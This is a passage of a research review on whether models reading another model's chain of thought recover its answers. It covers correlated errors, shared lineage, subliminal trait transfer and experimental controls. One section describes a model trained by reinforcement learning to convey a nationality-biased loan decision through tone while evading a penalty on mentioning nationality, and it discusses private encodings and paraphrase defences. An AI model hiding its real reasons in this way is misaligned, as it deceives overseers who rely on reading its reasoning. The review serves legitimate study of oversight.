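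| Experiment | Writers → readers | Shared lineage | Question | Stated answers | No-reasoning baseline | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Five models in both roles | Four of the five built on Qwen | Visible | Deleted | Reported, not subtracted | Agreement among readers; correctness |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three → four | 4 of 12 pairs within Qwen3 | Visible | Kept, but located | Reported, not subtracted | Correctness |
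| Aggarwal and colleagues | Four → seven | 5 of 28 pairs within one family | Visible | Kept, as described | None for agreement | Agreement with the writer; correctness |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Twelve → two | No shared family | Visible | Kept; left out in a check | Not subtracted | Correctness |
| Viteri and colleagues | One → three | Different families | Hidden | Kept | Compared over training | Probability of the right answer |
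| Li and Goyal, help test | Three → ten | Some readers trained on a writer's outputs | Visible | Kept, but counted | Readers almost always failed alone | Correctness |
| Replication with hinted reasoning | One → two | One close relative, one distant | Visible, without the hint | Kept | Subtracted | Agreement with the writer's wrong answer |
| Anwar and colleagues | Several pairs | Identical copies, or models from one developer | Visible | Kept, except in one task | Subtracted | Correctness |

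The replication with hinted reasoning comes closest to measuring answer recoverability, because it subtracts a baseline and scores agreement with the writer's own answer. But it left the stated answers in the reasoning, and both of its readers are partly derived from Qwen models. No experiment in the table combines an unrelated reader, deleted answers, a subtracted baseline and a score for agreement with the writer.

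Shared lineage is a particular concern with Pal and colleagues' average, because six of the ten model pairs in it consist of two Qwen descendants. The other four pairs all include GPT-OSS-20B.

The accuracy figures suggest that shared ancestry matters less than it might seem. GPT-OSS-20B, which is unrelated to the Qwen models, lost far more accuracy than either 32B Qwen model when given the 1.5B Qwen descendant's poor reasoning. Shared ancestry may still have raised the measured agreement, but GPT-OSS-20B evidently followed the reasoning too.

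In Cheng and colleagues' study, the clearest overlap is between the two Qwen3 writers and the readers Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, since Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is harder to classify because its base model is Meta's Llama, but it learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SmolLM3-3B comes from Hugging Face, which made none of the writers, but it may still share training data with them because developers of open models often train on reasoning that other companies' models wrote.

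### Shared data and shared mistakes

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes even without reading each other's text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of which have ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and every pair exceeded its chance rate.

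A shared developer or architecture explains only part of this agreement. In a regression on the same data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and base architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on their errors about 13 points more often. An accurate reader from another company can therefore share more of the writer's mistakes than a weak reader from the same company.

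Public information about how models are related can also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. Some shared mistakes may instead be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong and will agree.

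Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities:

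observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 36% of the questions and make the same mistake on another 4%, so their expected agreement is 40%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

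The formula resembles the one for the share of disagreements that a text removes, but it subtracts a theoretical rate instead of a measured one. Goel and colleagues want to detect shared mistakes, so their correction deliberately leaves them in, but an experimenter testing recoverability has to remove them to measure what a text contributed.

Suppose a writer model gets 100 five-option questions wrong, and a reader model working alone gets 60 of the same questions wrong. Each question has four wrong options, so if the two models' errors were independent, the reader would choose the same wrong option as the writer on a quarter of the 60, or 15 questions. Suppose the experimenter instead finds 30 matches when the reader works without the text, and 70 when it has the text. The text then accounts for 40 extra matches, whereas comparing the 70 with the 15 expected from independent errors would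 attribute 55 to it.

Models can choose the same wrong answer much more often than in this example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the reader would match the writer on 52 of the 100 questions without seeing the text, and only 18 matches could be attributed to the text. Matching wrong answers are good evidence that a reader used the text only to the extent that they occur more often than they would without it.

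The problem is likely to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. A measured baseline is therefore even more important for a capable reader than for a weak one.

Shared mistakes also affect readers that check another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A reader that accepts a flawed step may do so because it would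 have made the same mistake.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove every effect of shared data. A reader may fail to recall a memorised solution when it sees only the question, then recall it when the writer's first lines supply a cue. On old competition problems, for instance, a prefix that names the right method might help a reader remember a published solution that both models saw in training. The improvement over the baseline would count as a gain from the text, although the text supplied only a cue and most of the answer came from memory. Newly written questions reduce this risk, provided they aren't close copies of old ones.

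### Conventions that carry a conclusion

A text can also lead readers to the writer's answer without giving an argument for it. Anwar and colleagues show this with a loan experiment adapted from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. This experiment is separate from the one in which a fine-tuned model hid a fact using six schemes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then predicts the decision from the summary.

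The researchers biased the data so that English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The sensible rule, that income should exceed expenses, predicted only 70% of the decisions. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded correct predictions and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and its predictions reached about 90% accuracy.

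The researchers then gave the summaries to the model's untrained base version, along with the applications with the nationality removed. Both the trained writer and the base model predicted 88% of the decisions correctly. The summary had improved the writer's accuracy by 11 points, and the reported gap implies that the base model gained about 22, because it started lower. In the previous section's terms, the normalised gap was −1.

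The base model could recover the decision from the summary without a private code, since a gloomy description of an applicant suggests rejection to almost anyone who has read similar documents. But the summary didn't contain the real reason for the decision. When asked for the applicant's nationality, the writer was right 44% of the time and the base model 46%, and the summary improved neither score.

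Subtracting a baseline does not remove a recovery gain of this kind, and deleting stated answers would not remove it either, because no single sentence states the decision. Readers of ordinary reasoning might similarly infer which answer the writer preferred from a confident tone, a long discussion of one option or a brief dismissal of another. Pal and colleagues warn of a related risk, that different models may share a bias towards a particular explanation.

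Anwar and colleagues suggest that all language models probably share the tendency that made the tone readable. That is plausible, but they tested only one reader, the model from which they had trained the writer. Testing a reader built on Llama or Gemma would show whether the convention extends beyond Qwen, and having people read the same summaries would show whether it extends beyond language models.

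Conventions can also become private with more training. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in Farquhar and colleagues' original experiment began with a similar scheme based on tone, but after many more steps of reinforcement learning it moved to one that gave the trained model an advantage over its base version. A reader test early in training may therefore be a poor guide to later versions of the model.

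Answer format is a simpler convention. A text can raise agreement just by showing the model that reads it how to present an answer, as probably happened with Gemma 3 12B on the science questions used by Aggarwal and colleagues.

### Shared weights and subliminal learning

The best evidence that related models can pass on something others miss comes from training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) outlines the basic procedure:

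1. The experimenter gives a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982".
3. The experimenter trains a student model on these sequences, which never mention the trait.
4. The student sometimes acquires the trait. It may name the cat as its favourite animal, or begin a reply with "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started training from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical argument for why shared starting weights should help. Under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights.

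Later experiments give conflicting results on whether a student model can pick up a preference from an unrelated teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an OLMo model of the same size, in both directions and with preferences for three animals. The student's preference for the animal fell in four of the six cases and never rose by more than 1.3 points.

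Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, though it was much weaker. They used small models that differed in controlled ways and trained many students with different settings. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every student trained on neutral numbers:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
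|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The two results are compatible. Tang and colleagues searched many settings for any sign of transfer, and most of their runs between unrelated models failed, so testing only one setting per pair of models could easily show no transfer. Tang and colleagues also used models without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, whereas the Qwen and OLMo models in the other experiment had received it.

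The special role of starting weights is less clear than it appears from the Pythia rows. In a parallel test with OLMo models, two models with the same starting weights but different training data did no better than two that shared neither. Only using the same finished model for both made a large difference, with success in 86% of runs and a median rise of 9.6 points.

Some of the signal is also simple enough for any model to use. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier work with chat models found that similar changes removed most of the transfer. So in at least some models, the trait is transmitted partly through which numbers appear most often, regardless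 of their order.

Other work narrows down the mechanism without settling it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that most of the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. It also points out that experiments with a teacher told to love owls can't show whether the student learns the preference or only the concept of an owl.

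### Why training results apply only by analogy

In these experiments, training changed the student's weights over many examples. In a transplant experiment, the reader's weights stay fixed while it processes a single text. The mathematical argument about shared starting weights is about how training changes a student, so it doesn't apply to this reader.

The texts also differ in content. A list of numbers contains almost nothing about cats, which is why the transfer is surprising. A chain of thought contains an open discussion of the question and usually the answer, so any hidden signal would compete with a much stronger visible one. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose. Prose can contain hints of a preference that any reader could learn from, and reasoning is more like prose than like lists of numbers.

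Still, something similar could happen when a model only reads. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* recounts evidence that telling a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern in training. Text in a reader's context also changes its internal activity. A reader with the writer's weights might enter a state closer to the writer's than another model would, and then give the same answer. Showing this would require readers that never train on the text.

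One result from Aggarwal and colleagues fits the idea that shared weights raise agreement. Phi-4 was the reader most resistant to corrupted reasoning overall, but it was fully susceptible to texts from Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft built from Phi-4. On the original GSM8K questions, Phi-4 lost 27% of its correct answers, averaged over the four models that wrote the texts. If it lost all of them with Phi-4-reasoning's texts, it lost only about 3% on average with texts from the other three.

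Phi-4-reasoning's corrupted texts badly misled other readers too. But Phi-4 seems to have gone from the hardest reader to mislead to one of the easiest, which is more than the quality of the texts alone would explain. The cause could be shared weights, training data or style, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell these apart.

Subliminal learning is relevant to how models become related. Developers often train small models on the reasoning of larger ones, which can pass on habits the developers didn't choose, as happened with the models Li and Goyal trained on reasoning from AM-Thinking-32B. Models with the same teacher may therefore have more in common than the visible content of their training data suggests.

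### What each control removes

No single control removes all of these effects:

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Answers and mistakes that the reader produces alone | Everything that depends on reading, including copying, tone and format |
| Text from another question | Effects of format, length and general style | Copying, clues in the tone, and recall prompted by the right text |
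| Paraphrase | Effects of exact wording and layout | Stated answers, tone and choice of facts |
| Hidden question | Answers that the reader works out from the question alone | Stated answers, and any part of the question that the text repeats |
| Readers of graded relatedness | Effects of habits that only close relatives share | Effects of habits common to nearly all models |

Using text from another question as the baseline can make a recovery gain look too large, because that text may mislead the reader. In Li and Goyal's distraction test, such text lowered models' scores by about 25 points on problems they could otherwise always solve. Measured against that lower score, a relevant text that neither helped nor distracted the reader would appear to add those 25 points. Experimenters should therefore also report the result with no text. Removing the final answer from the unrelated text would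 also help, since a reader might otherwise copy it.

Paraphrasing can change the answer as well as the style. Anwar and colleagues applied their harsher paraphrasing prompt to 2,000 loan summaries that contained no hidden code. After paraphrasing, the accuracy of a model judging the summaries rose from 71% to 74% on loans that should be accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on loans that should be rejected. The paraphrases had replaced exact figures with vague descriptions, which removed some of the reasons for rejection. A fall in agreement after paraphrasing may therefore mean that the text lost ordinary information.

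A paraphraser can also translate private conventions so that outsiders can use them. In the coin task, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the large-vocabulary writer's reasoning. They rewarded it when the gap between the writer and a plain outsider shrank, and penalised it when the writer's own answer changed. The trained paraphraser almost closed the gap, mainly by increasing what the outsider gained, while one trained only to preserve the answer did not. An experimenter who wants to find out whether a private convention exists therefore also needs to test the outsider on the original text.

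Hiding the question works best when the experimenter can hide only the part that gives the answer away. Anwar and colleagues removed only the applicant's nationality from the loan application, so the base model still had the facts needed to interpret the summary. In most mathematics problems, the part that gives the answer away is harder to separate from the rest.

**Readers of graded relatedness** are the only control in the table aimed at shared weights. A useful series would start with a copy of the writer, followed by its base model, a smaller model from the same family, and models from other developers. The readers should be as similar in ability as possible, because ability also affects how much a reader gains from the chain of thought.

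An experiment with existing models could partly separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned both Qwen and Llama models on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. If one of these Qwen models wrote the chains of thought, a fine-tuned Llama reader would share its reasoning data but not its base model. An ordinary Qwen2.5 reader of similar ability would share its base model but not that data. If the Llama reader recovered more of the writer's answers, the more likely cause would be shared reasoning data. If the Qwen2.5 reader recovered more, it would be shared weights or earlier training. A third reader with neither connection would show how many of the answers an unrelated model could recover.
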